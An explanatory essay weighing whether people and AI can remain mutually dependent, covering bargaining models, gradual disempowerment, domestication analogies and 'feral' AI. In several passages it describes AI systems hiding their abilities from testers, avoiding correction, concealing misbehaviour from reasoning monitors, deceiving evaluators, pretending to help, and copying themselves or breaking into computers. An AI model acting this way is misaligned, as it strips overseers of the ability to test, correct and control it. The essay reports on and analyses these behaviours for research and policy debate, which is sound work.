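In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese report, Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

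A robot needs a very high success rate at each step to complete long jobs reliably. At 96 percent per step, it would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it would do so 98 percent of the time.

These results weaken the argument that robots must lag behind software, though they do not show that robots could run the supply chain for AI. Once one robot has learned to close a toolbox, engineers can copy the skill to every robot of the same design, but each robot still has to be built in a factory.

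People remain necessary at every stage of the supply chain, though some stages need fewer of them than before:

- *Mining.* Driverless trucks carry ore in some large mines, but people maintain the trucks and plan the digging.
- *Chips.* Automated carriers move silicon between the machines in a chip factory. Engineers still install and repair those machines, and the most advanced ones can take months to install.
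- *Power.* Software balances much of the supply on a grid, while crews build power stations and mend lines after storms.
- *Construction.* Electricians, welders and crane drivers build data centres on sites that change from day to day, which is much harder for a robot than sorting brackets.

AI would stay dependent on people as long as even one stage needed them, but the number of people needed could fall a long way before reaching zero.

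### How long exchange can protect people

In November 2026, Mohseni published a mathematical model of how long mutualism between people and AI could last. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. They need not negotiate, but what each does must affect the other. The relationship is a mutualism if both are better off than they would be without each other, which for people means better off than they were before AI.

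The model starts with four quantities:

- x is the share of the resources that people get. AI gets the rest, 1 − x.
- s is how productive resources are in human hands, compared with before AI.
- κ (kappa) is AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources.
- θ (theta) is AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it does not need them at all.

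The first step is to find what share of resources people need to stay as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni measures their wellbeing as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources raises wellbeing by less than the one before. Before AI, people had everything, so x and s were both 1. Their wellbeing stays the same as long as s times x equals 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need one fifth of them.

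The second step is to find how much an AI that cared nothing for people would give up in return for their help. If it leaves them a share x, it produces κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without their help, it produces κθ. Sharing is worthwhile only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the AI will give up a share smaller than 1 − θ.

Both sides can therefore gain only if 1/s is smaller than 1 − θ, or

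θ < 1 − 1/s

The AI must also leave people enough to keep them working, but this calculation assumes that share is small. When resources are five times as productive, the limit is 0.8.

| AI's independence | Most that AI would leave to people | People's wellbeing at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 157% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 145% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 123% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 100% |
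| 0.9 | 10% | 62% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The AI's capability, κ, multiplies both sides of its choice and so cancels out of the condition. An AI that became a thousand times as capable while remaining half dependent on people would have the same reason to pay them. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of AI's labour, chips and power still depends on people, as well as what AI can do.

Competition between AI systems for human help would raise what people received, but never above 1 − θ. Comparative advantage does not remove this limit, just as it did not save the horse, because what people add must still be worth more than the share they need.

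### The cost of a breakdown

Below the limit, a bargain that benefits people is possible, but they may not get it. The terms they can insist on depend on what would happen if cooperation broke down. People would then lose some fraction of their former wellbeing, which Mohseni calls the cost of conflict for people. The loss could come from a war, or from AI outbidding them for land and energy. It would probably grow as people came to rely on AI, because a city whose hospitals and water supply ran on AI would suffer badly if the AI stopped.

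Suppose AI's independence is 0.5, resources are five times as productive, and people would lose half their former wellbeing in a breakdown. The AI could leave people up to half the resources and still gain. But if it has nearly all the bargaining power, it only has to offer them slightly more than they would get in a breakdown, or about 8 percent of the resources. People would accept and end up about half as well off as they were before AI. Colonists in Spanish America likewise needed Native labour but left the labourers little to live on.

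People might also be able to reduce the AI's output, for example by cutting off its electricity. Without that threat, an AI with an independence of 0.9 would leave them at most 10 percent of the resources, half of what they need. If they could destroy 15 percent of its potential output, the limit would rise to 25 percent. But if that output grew tenfold while the damage stayed the same, the damage would be only 1.5 percent of potential output, and the limit would fall to 11.5 percent. Mohseni does not count a relationship based only on threats as mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people.

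To see how often exchange was enough, he ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A bargain that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but people received one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show that bargaining power matters a great deal even while AI still needs people.

### How much a fully independent AI would have to care

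Once AI no longer needs people and people cannot threaten it, they keep what they had only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment as α (alpha), the weight the AI gives to people's wellbeing. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its own goal.

Leaving people the share they need costs the AI κ/s of its own goal. It raises people's wellbeing from zero to 0.63, the level before AI. The AI will accept that cost only if

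α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ/s

With resources still five times as productive in human hands, the weight that the AI must give to people is at least:

| AI's capability | Minimum weight on people's wellbeing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

As capability rises, the AI gives up more of its own goal for each field it leaves to people, so the required alignment approaches 100 percent. This trend matters more than the individual percentages, which mean little because they depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs.

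That result assumes the AI's goal is open-ended, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it as it becomes more capable. When Mohseni removed this assumption, some care was still necessary in 63 percent of his runs, but none required a weight of 90 percent or more. The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect therefore depends on AI having open-ended goals, which is plausible for some systems but far from certain for all.

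Besides food and land, people may want the power to correct an AI. An AI with any goal, even a modest one, has a reason to avoid correction, because correction might replace that goal. In an extension of the model, people who value this power need the AI to care about them to some degree, whether or not its goal is open-ended. The better their oversight works, the more the AI stands to lose from it, and the more the AI must care about them to accept it.

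### Whether people would stop in time

Richards and colleagues expected people to notice each step towards full automation and intervene if necessary. Mohseni examined two obstacles.

A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to be generous later. Suppose people could halt AI development now and keep a fairly good arrangement. If they expect a much worse one once AI is independent, they should halt, even if a shared future could have made both sides better off. A promise would solve the problem only if something could enforce it against a far more powerful AI. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up enforceable commitments while people can still refuse to continue development.

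The other obstacle is concealment. If people would halt any highly capable AI, then such an AI gains by appearing less capable, provided that hiding its abilities takes little effort and usually works. Tests would then fail to show how capable it is, which is what people needed to know. Even an aligned AI would have this incentive if it valued continuing to operate, so evidence of concealment would not prove that the system was hostile.

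AI's physical dependence on people should be easier to observe than its capability. An AI can deliberately answer a test question wrongly, but a chip factory with no staff is hard to conceal. This supports Richards and colleagues' idea of watching the supply chain. It is less certain that anyone would act on what they saw, because the factory's owner would be saving money on staff.

### Mitochondria, cattle and other unequal partners

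Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food inside our cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside a larger cell well over a billion years ago. Most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over the mitochondria. Mitochondria persist because nearly all complex cells still need them.

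At least one host stopped needing its mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, acquired another way to do an essential job that they do, and later lost them altogether. The American horse population shrank for a similar reason, as people found other ways to do the work horses did.

Mitochondria show that being needed can protect a weaker partner for a very long time if a substitute is hard to find. But AI companies and their customers, unlike cells, deliberately look for ways to replace human work, so people should not expect being needed to protect them for as long.

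Domestic animals survive, but farmers control when they breed, what they eat and when they die. Biologists call domestication a mutualism because both partners leave more descendants, and there are far more cattle than there would be without farmers. But a large population doesn't mean that the animals live well. There are billions of chickens, and most of those raised for meat die within a few months.

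Mohseni argues that if a relationship with AI lasted in this way, people would be the domesticated partner, which is what those who hope for mutualism want to avoid. Pets are a more encouraging precedent, because people feed many dogs and cats out of fondness even though the animals do no useful work. In Mohseni's terms, though, fondness is alignment, so the example supports his conclusion that AI would have to care about people once it no longer needed them. Pets also have little say in where they live or whether they breed.

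Species that cooperate in the wild often protect themselves by withholding something their partner needs. Soybean plants, for example, house bacteria in their roots that supply them with nitrogen. If some of the bacteria stop supplying it, the plant cuts their oxygen supply. This works because the bacteria need the plant. Workers who strike rely on the same kind of leverage, and lose it when their employer can manage without them.

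### Laws, growth and being left alone

Laws might protect people after their work lost its value. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from their property if they and AI systems accepted the same laws. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that people and AI systems both gain by continuing to trade.

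Mohseni replies that trade gives an AI a reason to obey the law only while trade is worth more to it than breaking the law, and that trade with people loses its value when they have nothing to offer. Somebody would then have to enforce the law. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on that AI caring about them. If developers built obedience to the law into every AI, he would count this as a form of alignment.

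His last point uses "alignment" more broadly than his model does, where it means giving weight to people's wellbeing. A system trained to respect property might do so without caring about the owners' wellbeing, as an accountant can protect the money of a client he dislikes. The model doesn't include this possibility, so it does not show that such training would fail.

Enforcement would also have to be strong. Suppose law-abiding AI systems leave 20 percent of their resources to people, while others leave nothing and use that 20 percent to grow faster. If inspectors caught half of the offenders and took 30 percent of their resources, the average penalty would be 15 percent. That is less than the 20 percent an offender gains, so offenders would spread.

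If inspectors caught 90 percent of offenders and took half, the average penalty of 45 percent would be enough. But if the inspectors were themselves AI systems, detection would get worse as more of them became offenders. With these figures, offenders would take over once they made up more than about 56 percent of the population. Mohseni recommends drawing inspectors from outside the population they inspect.

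Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic about institutions. In his simulations, people and AI reach a stable and mutually beneficial relationship under suitable governance, while too little or too much governance can lead to domination or hold back development. But he assumes in his equations that each side keeps supplying what the other demands, so the simulations don't show that the relationship would survive after people had nothing left to supply.

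Economic growth might help by greatly reducing the resources needed to support people. In Mohseni's model, if people's use of resources became more productive as fast as AI became more capable, the required alignment would stop rising. With s equal to κ, for example, the minimum weight on people's wellbeing would stay at about 61 percent. He agrees that this could happen but doubts it could last long, because people cannot live on ever smaller amounts of land, food and energy. Growth also gives an indifferent AI no motive to provide even small amounts of these.

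Finally, an AI that did not need people might leave them alone. The mutualism would end, but people would be no worse off than before AI, as long as the AI did not take their resources.

### States and markets that need people

A firm or a government can also stop needing people, even if the AI it uses has no goals of its own. In *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) see this as the main danger, since institutions serve people partly because they need them.

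Mohseni's model makes this argument more precise if the second party is the owners of AI instead of AI itself. Alignment then means how much those owners care about everyone else.

An AI that needs people in general does not give any one group much leverage. If a company can hire any of a thousand similar workers, each has to accept nearly the worst terms the others would take. The same is true of people helping an AI that can get human help from many places. They can get better terms only if they act together or control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

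Mohseni works through an example in which an elite, 5 percent of the population, controls AI's essential supplies. Even without any alignment, the elite stays better off than before AI until AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay as well off as before when independence is 0.5. But he assumes that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose in a breakdown. With the same power and losses as the elite, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

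Oil states offer some evidence from politics. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross, who found that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway, a well-known exception, was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive, at least for some decades, when a government comes to depend less on its citizens. But Norway's government still needed citizens to work as teachers, soldiers and police, and AI might replace those workers too.

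Culture may depend on people in a similar way. Beliefs that stopped their followers from working or having children have usually died out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes critical of the argument, accepts that this limit would weaken if AI did the work, because a society could then adopt ideas that harmed people and still prosper economically.

### Would owners and rulers keep control?

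The same notes contain a strong economic objection. If human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages close to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent. People as a whole would then stay rich, although a few of them might own most of the wealth.

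For people as a whole to lose economic power, AI would have to acquire property, or manage people's property without serving their interests. Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and AI systems own 1 percent. If AI's capital grows by 10 percent a year and people's by 5 percent, because people spend part of their returns on living expenses, AI will catch up after about 99 years. If AI's capital grows by 30 percent a year, it will catch up after about 22 years. A tax on AI's wealth could prevent either outcome, but only if people still controlled the government.

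*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replies that the aristocracy owned a great deal of capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet lost its relative power, partly because the most valuable forms of capital changed. The example shows that ownership does not guarantee lasting control. It gives much less reason to worry about survival, since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after they stopped governing.

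The notes on gradual disempowerment question why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they lost power. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

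This is a convincing objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. But if a few owners kept control while most people lost their livelihoods and influence, AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would still have displaced most people.

The author also sketches how the stronger claim could come true. Hundreds of companies sell AI products, and those that flatter their users and hand more decisions to AI win customers. People gradually come to accept AI spending resources on its own projects. Cautious investors keep some control, but they start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. This scenario requires AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. The author doubts that it would last, because people would ask the same AI systems to help fix the problem, and fairly honest systems would do so. If the systems were dishonest, the danger would be the more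 familiar one of AI that deliberately seeks control.

A slow loss of power would also give people time to respond, and they might start early because, as Jedlička points out, people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will make people unnecessary could cause strikes, new laws or violent conflict long before that happens. He argues that the largest disruptions may come from such reactions. This makes a smooth, gradual loss of power less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make a good outcome more likely.

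A strike by electricians or chip engineers could stop AI development while data centres still need them, but most people may see little reason to strike at that stage. By the time many have lost their incomes, fewer will have work they can withhold.

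## Is AI evolving like a wild species or being bred like a domestic one?

People design AI systems and choose which ones to keep. No incumbent in the earlier cases had that power over its newcomer. If developers can give AI the traits they want, they could make it harmless to people however capable it becomes. Some researchers doubt that they can, because they expect competition to determine which AI systems survive, much as natural selection determines which animals do.

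### How natural selection could act on AI

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection:

- *Variation.* The members of a population differ from one another.
- *Differential fitness.* Some members leave more offspring than others because of those differences.
- *Heredity.* Offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that matter.

Computer programs, like animals, can meet the conditions for natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will. Companies build many different systems, customers prefer some of them, and developers copy the successful ones or base the next version on them.

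Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour selfish systems, meaning systems that spread with little regard for people. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the first one's options, plus illegal ones that are occasionally more profitable. If the rival grows as a result, other companies will copy it. Nobody has to want selfish AI for this to happen, and a few careful developers could not prevent it. It could also happen quickly, because a generation of AI lasts months or less.

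The argument's weak point is its assumption that selfish agents have a competitive advantage. An agent that breaks the law may get its owner a large fine and drive away many customers, in which case competition would favour the honest agent.

### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but reply that these are only a minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees, depending on how it works. Wild animals change through many small, random mutations and inherit traits mainly from their parents. AI developers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from rivals and, most importantly, can partly predict what a change will do.

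Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domestic animals. Farmers also select ruthlessly, letting only a few bulls breed, yet the result is docile cattle. Competition favours whatever traits are rewarded by whoever controls reproduction, and most customers want helpful, obedient AI. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of power to AI, makes the related point that evolution shaped human goals around reproduction, whereas engineers shaped AI.

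But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human supervision. Domestic animals give some reason for concern, because escaped cats, goats and pigs are among the most destructive invaders on islands.

### Do developers get the traits they select for?

Breeders can select only for traits they can recognise. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that newer AI models score better on tests of alignment because companies compete to provide it. Companies also retrain models that deceive people. This is encouraging, but a system could also raise its score by behaving well only where testers can see it.

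*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that AI agents that had harmed an outside company seemed to have acted mainly to learn how they were scored.

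Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* how selection can remove a trait that nobody meant to remove. They set up populations of 20 AI agents to do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had a modified version of a profitable agent's instructions.

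In one market, an agent earned 100 units for each answer and lost 500 if the answer was wrong. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In another market, there was no penalty for mistakes, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent.

Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but agents that worked through problems step by step went bankrupt because they wrote more. At the initial average of 309 tokens, an agent lost 209 units a round and ran out of its starting 1,000 in the fifth round. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy ended at 67 percent, which is good evidence that selection caused the collapse. The agents never learned the payment rules, so they could not have planned the collapse.

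Chicken breeders selected for fast growth and got birds with weak legs. Paying for AI work under a badly chosen rule could be a similar mistake. If the rule led to wrong answers in arithmetic, buyers would soon notice and change it, but a gradual loss of honesty would be harder to notice.

Pilgrim and colleagues cite two other studies, whose results were mixed. El and Zou found in 2025 that training models to win an audience's approval also made them behave more harmfully. In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a game about giving for ten generations, and cooperation rose among agents built on one company's model but fell among agents built on another's. So far, developers seem fairly good at producing traits they can measure and much less reliable at producing those they can't.

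### Could AI go feral?

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment.

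Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, was an ecosystem in this sense. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some became parasites on others. Researchers kept the programs inside a closed system. Müller and his co-authors think the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, is moving in the same direction. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

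AI could also evolve much faster than animals. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that an AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, calls inheriting learned improvements Lamarckian evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that an AI might find and borrow the code it needed to survive, as bacteria borrow antibiotic-resistance genes. Boudry and Friederich count borrowing and deliberate design as reasons to think natural selection will matter less. They are right as long as people do the designing, but the same abilities would make a feral AI more dangerous.

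Müller and his co-authors also doubt that domestication is a safe comparison. Farmers choose animals for traits such as milk or coat colour, which have little effect on how easy the animals are to control. Developers choose AI for its intelligence, and people may need to be more intelligent than what they breed to control it. Boudry replies that chess programs have long played better than every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces, so it is weak evidence about agents that can run other programs and spend money.

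They also disagree about what happens when many people can copy and modify AI, for example after a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Müller and his co-authors think this resembles an ecosystem. Boudry compares it to thousands of people breeding dogs for different traits, and argues that such variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. That is plausible, but variety also makes it more likely that somebody breeds a dangerous system, and one escape might be enough, much as a few releases were enough to establish grey squirrels in Britain.

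A feral AI would be hard to eliminate, because every attempt would favour the copies best at surviving it. If a clean-up program deleted 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of a rare resistant kind, the resistant kind would make up a larger share of the copies that remained.

| Clean-ups so far | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 9,990 | 500 |
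| 2 | 100 | 250 |
| 3 | 1 | 125 |

The total has fallen from a million to 126, but nearly all the survivors are resistant. If they multiply, the same program will work much less well.

Boudry accepts this danger but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the software that detects them have been improving for decades, and neither has won. Well-behaved AI could help hunt feral AI, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. That last point does not hold for a parasite that can survive in another host, as squirrelpox does. But a feral AI would have to run on computers that people maintain, so for now it would resemble a parasite with only one host.

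One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. AI bred to be docile might likewise stay fairly docile after escaping, at least for a while.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Copying alone meets only part of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which also require the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread. Boudry is therefore right that AI is still mostly under its breeders' control, but the experiments show that escape is technically possible.

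Their better argument is that even careful breeders can test only how a system behaves, so they may miss rare failures. A system that passes 10,000 tests without a serious failure could still fail about 3 times in 10,000, because a system with that failure rate would pass every test about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a million uses would lead to about 300 serious failures.

Müller and his co-authors want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

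### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a mixture of wild and domestic evolution. In the model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each one gets. People therefore control fitness, meaning how many successors a system can leave, but they can choose only among the designs that AI systems produce.

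AI systems won't necessarily get better, because if every system designs a slightly worse successor, people have nothing better to choose. Harris considers the case where success has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving an exact copy that goes on copying itself. Good designs are then never lost, and Harris shows that success rises to the highest level within reach.

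The most successful systems may not be the most useful ones. Suppose evaluators give computing power in proportion to a score. An honest system earns 10 points for its ability. A deceptive system earns 9 for its ability and another 3 by fooling the evaluators, for a total of 12. It leaves 1.2 times as many successors as the honest system in each generation, so if the two start out equally common, the deceptive kind is about 38 times as common after 20 generations (1.2²⁰).

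In Harris's model, ability and deception both rise to their highest possible levels. He therefore suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems would then no longer gain by fooling people, though he acknowledges that they could still exploit flaws in the tests. The model assumes that deception pays and evolves independently of ability. Its result would reverse if evaluators reliably caught and punished deception.

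### When selection favours helping people

In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a model of natural selection, in which some kinds of AI become more common than others. Unlike Mohseni's model of bargaining, it doesn't require an AI to weigh its options.

Dependence alone does not favour helpful AI, because helping gives a system an advantage only if people favour the systems that helped them. If helpful systems make people richer and people then support more AI of every kind, selfish systems share the benefit without having contributed to it.

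In the model, AI systems belong to lineages, such as all the copies of one company's AI. Each copy either helps people, which slows its own spread, or does nothing but spread. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage, because the copies share software and data centres. People then restore some of the copies, favouring those that helped.

Suppose a failure occurs about once in 20 AI generations. Copies normally multiply by 1.5 in each generation, but helping reduces a copy's offspring by a tenth. After a failure, people restore every copy that helped and no others, so a lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. Helping therefore acts as insurance, and a lineage grows most when half its copies help. Over 20 generations with one failure, such a lineage grows about 420-fold, compared with about 300-fold for one in which every copy helps.

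When people only restore copies and offer no other rewards, selection favours the share

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

- f is the share of AI activity that helps people. It is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1.
- p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation.
- c is the fraction of its offspring that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is how accurately people choose, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for no mistakes.
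- a is AI's ability to recover by itself, as a fraction of what human help adds for each restored copy.

The share that selection favours may not be enough for people to survive. If AI can keep growing faster than people without their help, the share of helpful activity must exceed

F = (H − G/E) / (B + H)

- F is the required share.
- B is how much helpful activity raises human population growth, per unit of exposure to AI.
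- H is how much selfish activity lowers it, also per unit of exposure.
- G is the growth rate of the human population without AI.
- E is the maximum exposure, which people approach as AI becomes far more numerous than they are.

Suppose B and H are both 1 and G/E is 0.2. The required share of helpful activity is then (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 1), or 0.4. At that share, helpful activity adds 0.4 and selfish activity subtracts 0.6, and the net loss of 0.2 cancels the growth people would have had without AI.

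With the same failure rate and cost of helping as before, the favoured share often falls below 40 percent:

| How accurately people choose | AI's ability to recover by itself | Share of helpful activity that selection favours | Above the required 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 45% | Yes |
| 90% | 5% | 32% | No |
| 80% | 5% | 10% | No |
| 100% | 25% | 26% | No |
| 100% | 60% | 0% | No |

These results come from a model, and nobody knows the real values of the quantities in it. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They assume that AI directly raises or lowers human population growth, without modelling the wages, food or laws through which it might do so.

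### How the incentive to help can disappear

Growing autonomy weakens the incentive to help people, as the last two rows of the table show. A lineage can also spend resources on its own backups. If this would save more copies than spending the same resources on helping people, selection favours making backups and not helping people at all.

The incentive can disappear even if the technology stays the same. Suppose repair crews can fully help 1,000 copies after a failure, and an AI's ability to recover by itself is worth 5 percent of full help. If the population grows to 10,000 copies, each restored copy gets a tenth as much help, so the same ability is worth 50 percent of that help. Even if people make no mistakes, the favoured share falls from 45 percent to about 3 percent.

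People may also stop choosing AI systems carefully. Finding out which systems are helpful takes effort, but free riders who make no effort benefit too. Lo and Zhao treat careful choice as an inherited habit. When its benefits go equally to everyone, careful people leave fewer descendants than free riders, and the habit dies out. Real societies have other ways to deal with free riding. Governments pay inspectors to check food, for example, and could pay others to check AI.

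When people's ability to restore AI depends on how many people there are, growth or decline in the human population can reinforce itself. More people can give AI more help, which makes it more helpful to them and lets their population grow further. Lo and Zhao ran one such case 1,000 times, varying only the timing of failures, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent of the runs. But in the model, AI could not drive people extinct if it needed them to recover from failures. As people declined, each failure would shrink the AI population more, and people could then recover.

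People can strengthen the incentive to help by rewarding helpful systems in ordinary times as well as after failures. If the extra reward makes up for what systems lose by helping, selection favours systems that always help.

Punishing selfish systems is less reliable. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent. Tests in this example misjudge one system in ten.

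| Growth lost by systems judged selfish | Most successful behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10% | Open selfishness |
| 30% | Really helping |
| 90% | Pretending to help |

If the penalty for selfishness is small, a system loses less by being penalized than by helping. If the penalty is very large, helpful systems that the tests misjudge as selfish lose so much that pretending to help becomes the better strategy. More accurate tests would let people punish selfish systems more severely without this effect.

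The effects of punishment may not outlast human control. Suppose people stop favouring helpful systems, and helping reduces a system's growth by 5 percent. After 50 AI generations, which might take one human generation, the ratio of systems that always help to selfish ones would fall to 8 percent of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰). Docility might therefore disappear much faster in feral AI than in feral dogs.
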